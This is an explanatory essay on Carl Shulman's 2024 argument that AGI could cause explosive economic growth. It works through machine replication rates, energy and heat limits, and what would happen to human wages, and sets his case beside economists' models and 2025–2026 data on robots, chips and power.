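# Carl Shulman's 2024 case for explosive economic growth after AGI

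## The 2024 interview and its central argument

Explosive growth means growth in world output of 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that advanced artificial intelligence would probably cause it. He made the case in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview of more than four hours that Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris published on 27 June 2024. His central claim is that once machines can do all the work people do, an economy can manufacture workers the way it now manufactures equipment, so output could double in months instead of decades.

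80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice, and Wiblin hosts its podcast. Shulman studied philosophy and then law, and writes a blog called Reflective Disequilibrium. According to Wiblin, he has spent about 20 years thinking about what cheap, human-level AI would do to the world. He is not an economist by training, and he says the great majority of economists disagree with him.

Shulman assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do every task people can do, including controlling robots. He also assumes that computers will eventually match the efficiency of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, or less than a cent's worth of electricity an hour. A machine that did the work of a $100-an-hour professional for all 8,760 hours of the year would produce $876,000 of work at today's wages. Shulman expects the price of such work to collapse as the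 supply grows, so the figure measures the machine's ability and does not forecast anyone's income. The efficiency assumption mainly affects how large a machine economy could become on a given supply of energy. Growth could take off with less efficient machines, as long as they earned more than they cost.

The prices and company figures in the conversation date from 2022 and 2023. Shulman mentions something that TSMC, the leading manufacturer of advanced chips, said "earlier in 2023", so at least part of the interview was probably recorded half a year or more before publication.

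### Growth rates as doubling times

The phrase most often associated with the interview, that the world economy could double in "well under a year", is Wiblin's summary of Shulman's view. Shulman did not dispute it, and his own estimates for robots and power equipment are in months. Wiblin compared it with a present doubling time of 15 years, or growth of 4.7% a year. That is somewhat high, since *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) puts the standard projection for world output at about 3% a year, or a doubling every 23 years. Shulman also uses Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth.

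| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size of the economy after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 times |

In a more extreme illustration, Shulman describes self-copying robots with unclaimed resources to spread into. If their number doubles twelve times in a year, there are 4,096 times as many at the end. He does not offer this figure as a forecast of world output.

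### Why labour limits growth today

Growth economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machinery is accumulable because a richer economy can invest more in building machines. Labour was also accumulable for most of history, because more output meant more food, which allowed the population to grow. Davidson dates the end of this pattern to about 1880, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children even as incomes rose. Since then, investment has improved workers' tools but has not led to more workers.

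A standard production function shows how much a fixed supply of labour limits output. The function is Y = A × K^0.35 × L^0.65, where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings), L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent 0.35 is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. If capital doubles while labour and technology stay the same, output is multiplied by 2^0.35, a rise of about 27%. A slightly different exponent changes this result only a little. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, put labour's share at 60% before any effect of AI, which leaves 0.4 for capital and raises the gain to 32%.

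Each further doubling of capital adds less output relative to its cost. With the same number of workers, a thousandfold increase in capital raises output only about elevenfold. Davidson's example is a world where people keep getting more laptops. At first they get more done, but eventually nobody is left to use the next one. Investors would notice falling returns well before then. In the formula above, doubling capital once cuts the return on the next machine by 36%, and at some point people would rather spend their money than invest it.

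If labour doubles along with capital, output is multiplied by 2^0.35 × 2^0.65 = 2, and the return on the next machine stays the same. Nobody can do this today because the human population grows by about 1% a year and could not grow much faster than 4% by ordinary reproduction. But if AI and robots can replace people in every job, investors can buy more labour as well as more capital, and diminishing returns to capital no longer slow growth in this formula.

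If a set of machines, robot workers included, produces goods worth its own cost in a year, and its owners put half of those goods into more machines, the stock grows by 50% a year, less wear and tear. It keeps growing at that rate until something other than labour runs short. If the same machines needed ten years to earn back their cost, growth would be 5%. Labour that can be built up like other capital therefore makes faster growth possible, but the rate depends on how quickly machines can pay for and copy themselves.

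### Duplication and innovation

All of this growth comes from duplication, with more of the same factories run by more of the same workers and no new ideas. Shulman distinguishes this from a second effect of AI, faster innovation, which raises A, the level of technology in the formula. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of factories at once. Doubling capital, labour and the level of technology together quadruples output. Innovation can make the growth rate rise over time, whereas duplication alone keeps it steady.

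Shulman had presented the evidence for this loop a year earlier, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Drawing on the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, he described a period in which the computing a dollar could buy rose about a millionfold while research effort rose 18-fold, or roughly 20 doublings of computing for four of research effort. If the computers were the researchers, each round of progress would add far more researchers than the next round required, and progress would accelerate. He granted that the ratio had probably worsened as chips neared their physical limits, and that any other scarce input would eventually slow the loop.

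Much of the scepticism about AI concerns innovation. Wiblin suggested to Shulman that extra intelligence might bring steeply declining returns, because a mind a hundred times larger than ours may be little better at predicting a chaotic world. Shulman agreed about prediction, guessing that even an economy a trillion times larger might extend the range of a local weather forecast by only a week or so. But a second factory produces as much as the first whether or not anyone has become cleverer. Japan's economy is much larger than Singapore's because Japan has many more people doing the same kinds of work. Growth by duplication requires only machines that match capable humans across the whole range of jobs.

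The two effects are harder to separate for speed. Shulman's shortest doubling times depend on cheaper robots and better solar panels than anyone could make in 2024, so the economy would need a fair amount of innovation to go from growing fast to doubling in months.

Ordinary computers have not already caused explosive growth, even though investment can multiply them almost at will, partly because they do too few kinds of work. They took over arithmetic, and billions of times more arithmetic ran into diminishing returns because the rest of the economy did not keep up. Shulman estimates that a doubling of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or some 15%. He expects that response to rise towards a full doubling as AI covers more tasks, so it is useful to watch. The total amount of computing has also been too small. He reckoned that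 one top AI chip of 2023 performs about as many operations as a human brain, so ten million new ones a year would add little more than 0.1% to the world's eight billion brains.

### The four premises

Put in order, the case for explosive growth rests on four claims.

1. **AI can do every task, physical work included.** Shulman thinks robots lack good control software above all, and that AGI would supply it. Until factories had built enough robots, people could lend their hands, with an AI directing them through a phone and headset.
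2. **Machines can copy themselves quickly.** The whole set of robots, chips, factories and power plants has to be able to reproduce itself in months, which many living things do far faster.
3. **Physical limits are far off.** Sunlight brings the Earth thousands of times the energy that people now use.
4. **Politics does not stop it.** No government, or group of governments, holds growth down to ordinary rates.

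The argument depends most on its opening premise. If even a few essential jobs still need people, labour remains a scarce input in those jobs, and the 27% calculation applies again in some form.

On politics, Wiblin pointed out that rich countries already struggle to build houses and power stations. Shulman replied that explosive growth would need only one permissive country to begin. France built cheap nuclear power but could not sell it to the whole world, so the countries that held back lost little. An automated economy could start in one place and keep expanding, first at home and then through its trading partners. Shulman suggested that a state like the United Arab Emirates might allow construction on this scale if it could raise its income a hundredfold. He expects its neighbours and rivals would then find it hard to refuse similar construction.

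This argument is more persuasive about building permits than about supply. A permissive country would still need advanced chips, and according to the interview, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones. A few governments could keep those chips from such a country, at least early on. Shulman accepted that the major powers might agree to slow down, and he hoped they would avoid the highest speeds. He did not estimate the odds of that, saying he would happily argue about anything from 10% to 90%. The slower course he had in mind would still mean 100% annual growth, with the economy doubling every year instead of every month.

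### Where the argument came from

Davidson had worked through much of the same economics three years earlier for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He imagined Google announcing robots that could do any human job for less money. Total labour would then be the sum of human and AI labour, and investment could increase it. When he changed standard growth models to reflect this, a wide variety of them produced explosive growth. Some of these models have no innovation loop and assume only that doubling capital and labour doubles output.

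He also made a historical argument. World growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Davidson's explanation is that larger populations produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed still more people, until falling birth rates ended this feedback. On this account, AI workers would restore it. The ancient figures are very uncertain, and Davidson notes that the preferred account in most papers on long-run growth is instead a single jump around the Industrial Revolution. The case for duplication holds under either account because it depends only on the production function.

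Shulman reviewed drafts of Davidson's study in depth, so their views are not independent. By the time he spoke to Patel, Shulman was advising Open Philanthropy and had worked out most of his later argument: AI speeds up AI research, the gains carry over to robotics, and the robot population eventually doubles every few months. In the 2024 interview, he defends the economics against objections at length.

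### How confident Shulman is

Wiblin asked how likely it was that the world would go through this kind of transition, or fairly clearly begin one, within 20 years. Shulman answered that it was "more likely than not". Because Wiblin included a transition that had only begun, this answer commits Shulman only to the view that a visible start is likely by the early 2040s.

Shulman was more confident about what would follow AGI than about when it would arrive. He said he was relatively confident that the transition would include a period of quite rapid growth, because AI can advance through better software, better chips or more chip factories, and if progress in one is slow at first, the others are still available. He thought it "quite likely" that self-replicating industry would then expand until natural resources ran short. He did not put a number on either judgement.

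A better-than-even chance requires high confidence in each of the argument's four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 41%; to pass 50%, each premise needs about 84%. Davidson's estimates show how much a sympathetic reader can differ from Shulman. In 2021, before the rapid progress of the following years, he gave more than a 30% chance to sufficiently advanced AI arriving this century, and more than a one-in-three chance to explosive growth if it does. Multiplying these minimums gives about 10%.

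Shulman does not appear to have publicly revised his estimates since 2024. Moll and Imas (2026) observe in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that forecasts like his have since become common among people who work in AI, but the two economists consider 4–5% a year a more reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years.

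## How fast machines could multiply, and the energy and heat limits

Once investors can buy labour as well as equipment, growth depends on how quickly machines can pay for or build their replacements. Shulman estimates this from the payback times of chips, robots and solar panels. He also cites plants and insects that copy themselves in days as evidence that physics allows much faster replication.

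### Payback times for chips, robots and solar panels

The H100, the Nvidia chip that Shulman compares to a human brain, has the shortest payback time of his examples. It cost about $30,000 when he spoke to 80,000 Hours. With software as capable as a skilled professional, it could do $100 worth of work an hour and earn back its price in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous use. One chip has too little memory for a brain-sized model, so Shulman imagines about 1,000 chips sharing a very large model and running it thousands of times as often as a brain would. The 300 hours is therefore an average across the group.

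He also explains why this figure is too low for a fast-growing economy. Chip prices spread the cost of a factory over years of production. In 2022 TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To pay for a second set of plant and equipment out of one year's sales, it would have to charge roughly $170 billion for the same chips, about 2.4 times as much.

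A shorter doubling time raises the price further, because fewer chips have to cover the cost of the new factories. If T is the doubling time in years, an H100 would cost roughly $30,000 × (1 + 100/(70 × T)). For a one-year doubling that is $73,000, which the chip would earn in a month if its work were worth $100 an hour. For a one-month doubling it is about $540,000, which would take more than seven months to earn, so the chips' earnings could not finance growth at that speed. The payback time and the doubling time match at about three months. If the value of the work fell to $10 an hour as AI became plentiful, they would match at about 11 months. The formula leaves out the factories of TSMC's suppliers, which would also have to multiply.

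Industrial robots cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Shulman thinks one with good control software could replace several factory workers. In a fuller calculation he gave Patel in 2023, a robot working around the clock might produce a few hundred thousand dollars of value a year and repay a $50,000 price within months. Mass production and the removal of human labour costs might then cut its cost to about $5,000. But a factory that normally pays for itself over ten years would have to do so in one, which raises capital costs about tenfold. Shulman judged that the savings would offset this increase and that the number of robots would double in less than a year. The tenfold fall in robot costs and the tenfold rise in capital costs are both round guesses, and the result depends on their cancelling out.

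The first large wave of robots would come from existing factories. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and Shulman calculates that the same mass of machinery would make a billion human-sized robots. He cites the conversion of American industry in the Second World War, which took several years, as a precedent.

The equivalent measure for power is energy payback time, the time a source must run to produce the energy used to make it. Shulman cites studies that found a payback time of under a year for the leading solar cells, and about two-thirds of a year for thin-film cells in the sunniest deserts. He accepts that building panel factories quickly would lengthen it. But the price of solar panels fell from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, and he expects another tenfold improvement, so he estimates a doubling time of about a month.

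At the historical rate of progress, solar panels would not improve that much early enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that panel prices have fallen by around 20% with each doubling of installed capacity. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes about ten more doublings, or a thousandfold expansion, so the one-month payback would come late in the boom. Shulman's estimate depends on AI improving panels much faster. Price is also only a rough guide to the energy needed to make a panel.

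### Comparisons with living things

Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed, a floating plant, takes a couple of days. Fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. Shulman finds the flies especially relevant because each has a small brain and a body that can act on its surroundings.

Wiblin objected that larger and more complicated organisms take longer to reproduce. Mice need perhaps a couple of months, and human populations grow by about 4% a year at best, doubling every 18 years. An economy that makes computer chips might therefore need years. Shulman agreed that the trend is real but attributed much of it to food and learning. Wild animals use most of the energy they get from food to find more of it, whereas farm chickens with unlimited feed grow larger than wild adults in six weeks. People also need years of education, while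 engineers can copy a trained AI onto every new chip.

This reply is more convincing about minds than about factories. A farm chicken grows quickly because an outside supply chain delivers its feed, but a self-copying economy must also build its supply chain. Shulman had made a similar point to Patel about bacteria that divide every 20 minutes. They need ideal conditions, and the equipment that provides those conditions takes longer to make. He still took living things as proof that fast copying is possible, but chose not to rely on his further bet that technology could outdo them.

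Fast growth in nature also runs out of inputs early. All the world's plants together capture about 10^14 watts, less than a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Shulman explains that in most of the ocean nutrients sink to the bottom, that deserts lack water, and that plants cannot build pumps. People and robots can, but the number of pumps would then have to double too. The biological cases prove that complicated things can copy themselves in days, but they don't show how long machines made of steel and silicon would take.

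### Estimates that start from today's factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group Forethought describes as a rough note, estimates the initial doubling time of robots in two ways. Both assume present-day machinery directed by cheap, highly capable AI.

One way to estimate how fast factories could multiply is to compare the value they add each year with the value of their capital. In 2022 US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (misprinted as billions in the note). If all of that output went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of new capital, which lengthens the estimate, but Forethought expects round-the-clock operation to more than make up for this. Better management by AI might cut the time by a further factor of two to four, giving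 a doubling time of about one year or less. This estimate covers only manufacturing capital, though, and the mines, power stations and railways that serve the factories would have to double too.

The other method asks how long a humanoid robot takes to earn its own cost:

- An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would produce $240,000.
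- At a cost of $100,000, the robot pays for itself in about five months.
- That cost assumes factories that pay for themselves over perhaps ten years. A one-year doubling would multiply this part of the cost by ten, and a two-year doubling by five.
- Over two years the robot earns nearly five times its original cost, so a doubling time of one to two years looks affordable.
- Replacing human designers and managers with AI might halve the cost, which brings the estimate back to about a year or less.

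Forethought gives this second calculation less weight. The note is inconsistent about its conclusion, which is "on the order of a year" in the main text but "a few years" for the real world in the appendix. Forethought expects growth to speed up afterwards, with the doubling time halving after every one to five doublings as experience makes robots cheaper. It uses fruit flies, whose populations double in days, and rats, whose populations take about six weeks, as guides to an eventual limit.

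MacAskill and Moorhouse show that how fast machines could multiply depends heavily on construction time. They calculate that a robot could pay for itself in under six months, but new power plants and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, even without permit delays. Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built very quickly, took ten months. In their example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three-quarters of them are used for this, which gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

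A simple formula combines the two delays. If working machines produce r times their own value in new machines each year, and each new machine takes L years to build, the growth rate g satisfies g = r × e^(−g × L). The table gives the resulting doubling times, assuming owners reinvest everything and nothing wears out.

| Payback time | No construction delay | One year to build | Three years to build |
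|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 weeks | 4.5 months | 9.5 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 17 months |
| 2 years | 17 months | 2 years | 2.9 years |

With a one-year delay, even a one-month payback leaves the economy doubling only every four or five months. For a one-month doubling, builders would have to finish chip plants and power stations in about two weeks. Shulman argues that current construction times reflect current incentives. Chip companies expand cautiously because demand might fall, and they need years to find and train staff. In a boom, he says, they would choose designs that are quick to build, even if these were less efficient over ten years, and AI would supply the expertise. He notes that some makers of complicated products have grown by 30% or 50% a year for many years. Those rates mean doubling every 1.7 to 2.6 years, which supports the slower estimates better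 than the monthly ones.

### Robots, chips and power in 2025 and 2026

Current data can only show how fast the parts of such an economy grow while people still do most of the work. Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, up 9% in a year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. At that rate, the stock would double every eight years. The federation expects annual installations to rise from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 8% a year.

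Shipments of humanoid robots are growing much faster, from a tiny base. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). Other counts differ widely. Two research firms put global shipments at 19,100 and 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). The head of another industry body gives a figure of more than 40,000 (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

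Prices have already fallen below Shulman's range. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of about $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Even if all the revenue came from those robots, the average price would be only about $31,000. But few humanoids are replacing factory workers. Entertainment, education and data collection accounted for over 60% of shipments, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in Yang's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Up Nearly 300%* (2026). Since Counterpoint counts 22,000 shipments in total, factories and warehouses received about 4,000 robots in six months. At these prices, a robot that could do a worker's job would pay for itself within months, but current robots cannot yet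 do enough of the work.

Chip production has come closer to the growth rates Shulman describes. Zhang (2026) reports in *TSMC Earnings Call* that TSMC expects its revenue to grow by about 44% in 2026, a rate that would double it in less than two years. Part of that growth may come from higher prices. The company plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way, but a factory it announced in October 2026 will not start mass production until the first half of 2028, about 15 to 20 months later. Zheng (2026) reports in *TSMC Quarterly Profit Hits Record High* that demand still far exceeds supply and that the company could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

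In 2023 TSMC got 6% of its revenue from AI chips and expected that share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman expected a larger share. By the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing brought in 68% of revenue, according to Zheng. That category includes other processors, but AI chips would have to make up less than 30% of it for their share of total revenue to be below 20%. That is unlikely because nearly every AI company buys from TSMC, so Shulman's forecast very probably came true about two years early.

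Electricity supply is growing more slowly. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects this to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). The same article reports that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging are limiting growth, and that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can support. Doubling in five years is fast for the power industry, but it takes 60 times as long as Shulman's one-month estimate. Shulman could reply that human labour still limits the production of transformers and power lines.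 Even so, the shortages show how many separate industries would have to speed up together.

### The limit on Earth

Sunlight reaches the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17 watts. Shulman supposes that people capture 5–10% of it, or 1–2 × 10^16 watts. Divided among 8 billion people, this is 1.25 to 2.5 million watts each, which he rounds down to a million. A million watts could run 50,000 brain equivalents of AI per person at the human brain's 20 watts, or 10,000 human-sized robots at the whole body's 100 watts. If each brain equivalent needed one H100, which draws up to 700 watts, a million watts would run only about 1,400 of them.

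MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humans now use 2 × 10^13 watts, roughly 0.01% of the sunlight reaching the Earth. Shulman's limit is 500 to 1,000 times higher than present use, which is nine or ten doublings. If energy use doubles at the same pace as the economy, the economy's doubling time determines how soon energy use reaches that limit.

| Doubling time | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
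| 23 years (the usual projection for world output) | 207–230 years |
| 2.5 years | 22–25 years |
| 1 year | 9–10 years |
| 3 months | about 2.5 years |
| 1 month | 9–10 months |

Explosive growth would be short. Even at one doubling a year, the economy would use up the Earth's spare energy within about a decade. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every three doublings, this would take a little over five years.

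Reaching the limit of a million watts per person would require covering about a fifth of the Earth with solar panels. This assumes panels of 40% efficiency, which Shulman considers achievable, and sunlight at ground level averaging about 190 watts per square metre over day and night. Because so much area is needed, Shulman looks to the oceans, which lie mostly outside any country's territory.

Materials are also a constraint. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a solar plant contains about 5.5 tons of copper per megawatt, so 10^16 watts would take at least 55 billion tons, while known and estimated deposits total 6.6 billion. The Earth's crust contains thousands of times more copper than the panels would need, but ordinary rock is only 0.006% copper, so each ton of metal would require processing about 17,000 tons of rock. Using a different conductor, or a design with far less copper, seems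 easier than mining ordinary rock.

### Waste heat and computing in space

Nuclear power would avoid the need for land, but it would add heat. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and a reactor releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in its fuel. A million watts for each of 8 billion people is 8 × 10^15 watts. Spread over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 16 watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 4 watts per square metre, so the heat would have roughly four times that effect. At the usual estimate of 3°C of warming per doubling, this suggests about 12°C of warming. If the million watts is electricity, the heat released would be about three times as large, because a typical reactor turns only a third of its heat into power.

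Waste heat becomes a serious problem well before energy use reaches a million watts per person. Human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. If reactors alone supplied the growth, six or seven doublings of energy use would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere.

Solar power is different because the sunlight arrives anyway, and most of it already turns into heat. Panels move some of that heat to wherever people use the electricity. They warm the planet only by absorbing light that the surface beneath would have reflected. This added heat is small over dark ocean and larger over bright desert sand.

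Shulman argues that industry could get around both limits by moving off the planet, starting with computing, because its products can return to Earth as data. He estimates that the rest of the solar system offers about 2 billion times as much energy and cooling capacity as Earth. That leaves room for 31 more doublings, which would take about three decades at one a year.

A computer in space can be cooled, but it has to radiate its heat because there is no air or water to carry it away. A flat panel at 27°C gives off about 920 watts per square metre from its two sides, so an H100 needs a little under one square metre of radiator, plus two or three square metres of solar panel. Companies have only begun to try computing in orbit. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100, and Google announced a plan to put two prototype computing satellites into orbit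 by early 2027. Rockets will limit how fast computing in space can grow as long as every panel and chip has to be launched from Earth. Self-copying industry there would need factories that can work with material from the Moon or the asteroids.

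## What would happen to human wages

If machines can do every job and copy themselves within a year or so, human labour is no longer the scarce input that limits growth. Three things could then happen to people's pay, and one can happen without the others:

- Wages fall relative to the income that AI and natural resources bring in.
- Real wages fall, so an hour of work buys less than it does today.
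- The labour share, the part of national income paid to people for their work, falls.

If output rises a hundredfold while wages triple, workers can buy three times as much as before, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 1.8%.

Shulman commits only to the fall in relative wages. To explain how people would vote, he asked 80,000 Hours listeners to imagine a typical person who could earn $500,000 a year by working, or receive $100 million a year from a share of land and resource revenue. Real wages here are far above today's, but work supplies only about 0.5% of the person's income. He did not offer these figures as a forecast.

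### What the AI labour would be worth

Shulman's largest number is his estimate of what all the AI work the Earth could power would be worth. His energy budget supports 50,000 brain equivalents for each person alive. If each brain equivalent worked around the clock at $100 an hour, it would produce $876,000 of work a year, and all 50,000 would produce $43.8 billion. He rounds this up to more than $50 billion.

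For 8 billion people the total is about $3.5 × 10^20, roughly three million times current world output. This is not an estimate of GDP, because it values every hour of work at the price of skilled labor while that labor is scarce. Shulman argues that if energy becomes a hundred or a thousand times more plentiful and cognitive work millions of times more plentiful, an hour of a lawyer's time has to become tens of thousands of times cheaper relative to a slice of toast. GDP would count the work at its new price. At 70 cents an hour, the same 50,000 workers would produce $307 million a year, less than a hundredth of the original figure. People would spend most of their money on the goods and services whose supply had grown least.

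### The ceiling on pay

Employers will not pay a person more than they would pay for a machine that does the same job equally well, so the cost of AI caps the pay of anyone it can replace. If one Nvidia H100 chip matches a human brain, as Shulman assumes, that cap is about 75 cents an hour, roughly a tenth of the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. A $30,000 chip that runs continuously for five years costs 68 cents an hour, and electricity adds about 7 cents. A person who took twice as long as the AI could earn at most half as much per hour. For physical work, a $50,000 robot costs $1.14 an hour over five years, before power and repairs.

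These figures leave out buildings, networks and the AI company's profit. They also assume that the chip's owner will accept earning back its price over five years. In an economy that doubles every year, investors could double their money elsewhere, so a chip would have to earn back its price in about a year. At $73,000, the price of an H100 when chip production doubles yearly, it would have to earn $8.33 an hour. The ceiling is higher during a boom and falls as growth slows, unless energy has become expensive by then.

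At first, a shortage of AI chips would raise the ceiling on wages further. Ten million new chips a year cannot replace billions of workers, so chip owners would use them for the best-paid work. Shulman notes that millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, mostly in management and technical professions, and that new researchers at OpenAI earn more than $1,000. As long as a chip can earn $100 an hour, using it for $10 work wastes $90. He therefore expects AI to take over research, engineering and management early, while people do the physical work under its direction. Robots would move into the lower-paid jobs later.

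Wages for manual work could rise during this phase, since every worker would have an expert giving instructions and workers would be scarce. But the lawyers and managers who had lost their jobs would compete for the same work.

### Two economic models of wages after AGI

The economist Pascual Restrepo turned the pay ceiling into a general result. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, divides work into bottleneck tasks, which growth cannot do without, and supplementary tasks, which can stay at a fixed level while everything else expands. As computing grows, AI takes over all the bottleneck tasks. If it takes over the rest as well, output becomes

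Y = A × (Q + H),

where Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing it would take to do everything people do, and A is the output from each unit. People and computers now add to each other's output instead of multiplying it, so more computing no longer makes a worker more productive. Each worker earns A times the computing needed to replace them. Supplementary jobs left to people pay less than this, because otherwise it would be worth automating them.

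Labour's share of income is H / (Q + H), which shrinks towards zero as computing grows. With Shulman's 50,000 brain equivalents for each person, the share would be about 0.002%.

Real wages need not fall with the labour share. In the version of Restrepo's model where AI also does science, technology multiplies all output, so wages rise as technology improves. If computing grew by 30% a year and technology by 15%, output would grow by about 50% (1.30 × 1.15 = 1.495) and wages by 15%. This is one way Shulman's $500,000 salary could be compatible with a vanishing labour share.

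Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and went back to the old methods. They would produce as much as they did before. If that were more than they earn in the AI economy, workers in a competitive market would already have moved there. The result covers workers as a group, so some could still lose badly.

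Korinek and Suh (2024) reach a bleaker result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and machines can do more demanding tasks over time. Automation raises wages at first because people concentrate on the tasks machines can't yet do, while plentiful machines do the others. Later, wages fall because too many people compete for the tasks that are left. Investment in new machines pushes wages back up, so the outcome depends on whether capital grows faster than automation spreads.

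| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Take over about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| AGI in 20 years | Everything by year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| AGI in 5 years | Everything by year 5 | Collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

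Wages can collapse even without explosive growth. In both AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year, well below the 30% threshold for explosive growth. The starting values in the simulations imply a wage of about 1.40 units of output, which falls by 64% to 0.5 after full automation.

The two models differ mainly in their starting point. Restrepo starts with people doing everything without machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines already do 61% of tasks at the start, which makes workers more productive. Without machines, those workers would also earn 0.5. Restrepo's guarantee therefore holds in both models, but it covers only what people could earn without machines. To keep today's wages, workers in the AI-free zone would also need today's factories, and AI companies would be bidding for the same land, energy and equipment.

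Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if inputs other than labour and computing are scarce, though he expects AI to expand the supply of many of them. The boom Shulman describes ends when natural resources run short, which is when the guarantee is weakest. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource that earns 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in their business-as-usual scenario, where there are always tasks that only people can do.

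### Comparative advantage

Some economists argue that people will always find work because AI will have more valuable uses than doing every job. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* illustrates this with humans and ants. Even ants might have something to trade with humans, because humans have other uses for their time, and the same could be true of people and a superintelligence.

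Suppose an AI system can either earn $100 an hour designing drugs or settle ten customer complaints an hour. Each complaint it settles costs $10 in lost drug design, so a person who settles one complaint an hour can charge up to $10 for it, despite being ten times slower. But if new chips lower the value of the AI's drug design to $1 an hour, the same person can charge only 10 cents.

Comparative advantage explains why wages stay above zero, but it doesn't guarantee that they cover food and rent. It also doesn't reserve whole occupations for people. Restrepo points out that if only people did an essential job, their fixed number would hold back the rest of the economy, so AI would do some of that job too. In standard trade theory, a large country that makes both traded goods sets their relative price, as the AI economy would in its trade with people.

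### Whether people would pay for human service

The pay ceiling does not apply if customers insist on a human. Shulman tests this exception with childcare, where many people expect the preference to be strongest. He argues that a mature robot nanny would be available day and night, teach better than the best human tutor, know what worked with millions of other children, and provide expert medical help in an emergency. Parents could also adjust how closely the child bonded with it. Covering all 168 hours of the week with human nannies would take more than four people working 40 hours each.

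Shulman also argues that if incomes are roughly equal, hiring someone for an hour costs about what you earn in an hour. Parents would have to spend all day looking after another family's child to pay for worse care for their own. Shulman jokes that Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk could take turns as each other's waiters, but billionaires do not spend their fortunes that way.

The cost argument works well for full-time personal care. It is weaker for services that many customers share, such as a concert where each of a thousand listeners pays for only a few seconds of the singer's time. It also depends on equal incomes, because if a few people own most of the resources, they can hire many who own little. And if human service is expensive because rich people value their free time, those who provide it will earn a lot.

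Restrepo agrees with Shulman that enough computing could make up for a missing human touch, citing an AI therapist who is always available and knows the patient perfectly. Korinek and Suh consider that society might reserve some jobs, such as priest or judge, for people. If there are enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Shulman's example makes childcare less likely to be reserved for people, but the total demand for human-only work is still a guess.

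### Redistribution and its weak point

Shulman expects governments to share the proceeds, so he is not worried about mass poverty. Some governments already spend about half of national income. If output rises a hundredfold and they keep spending the same fraction, people can be a hundred times richer without working. Wiblin suggested that redistributing 1% of world output might be enough. In an economy a hundred times larger, that would give everyone as much as today's average output per person.

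Taxes would also do less harm. High taxes on wages and investment discourage work and saving, but auctioning the right to use land or sunlight does not reduce the amount available. However, governments that now rely on taxing wages would have to switch to this new tax base, and their income might fall before the new revenue arrived. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource and paying its returns to everyone.

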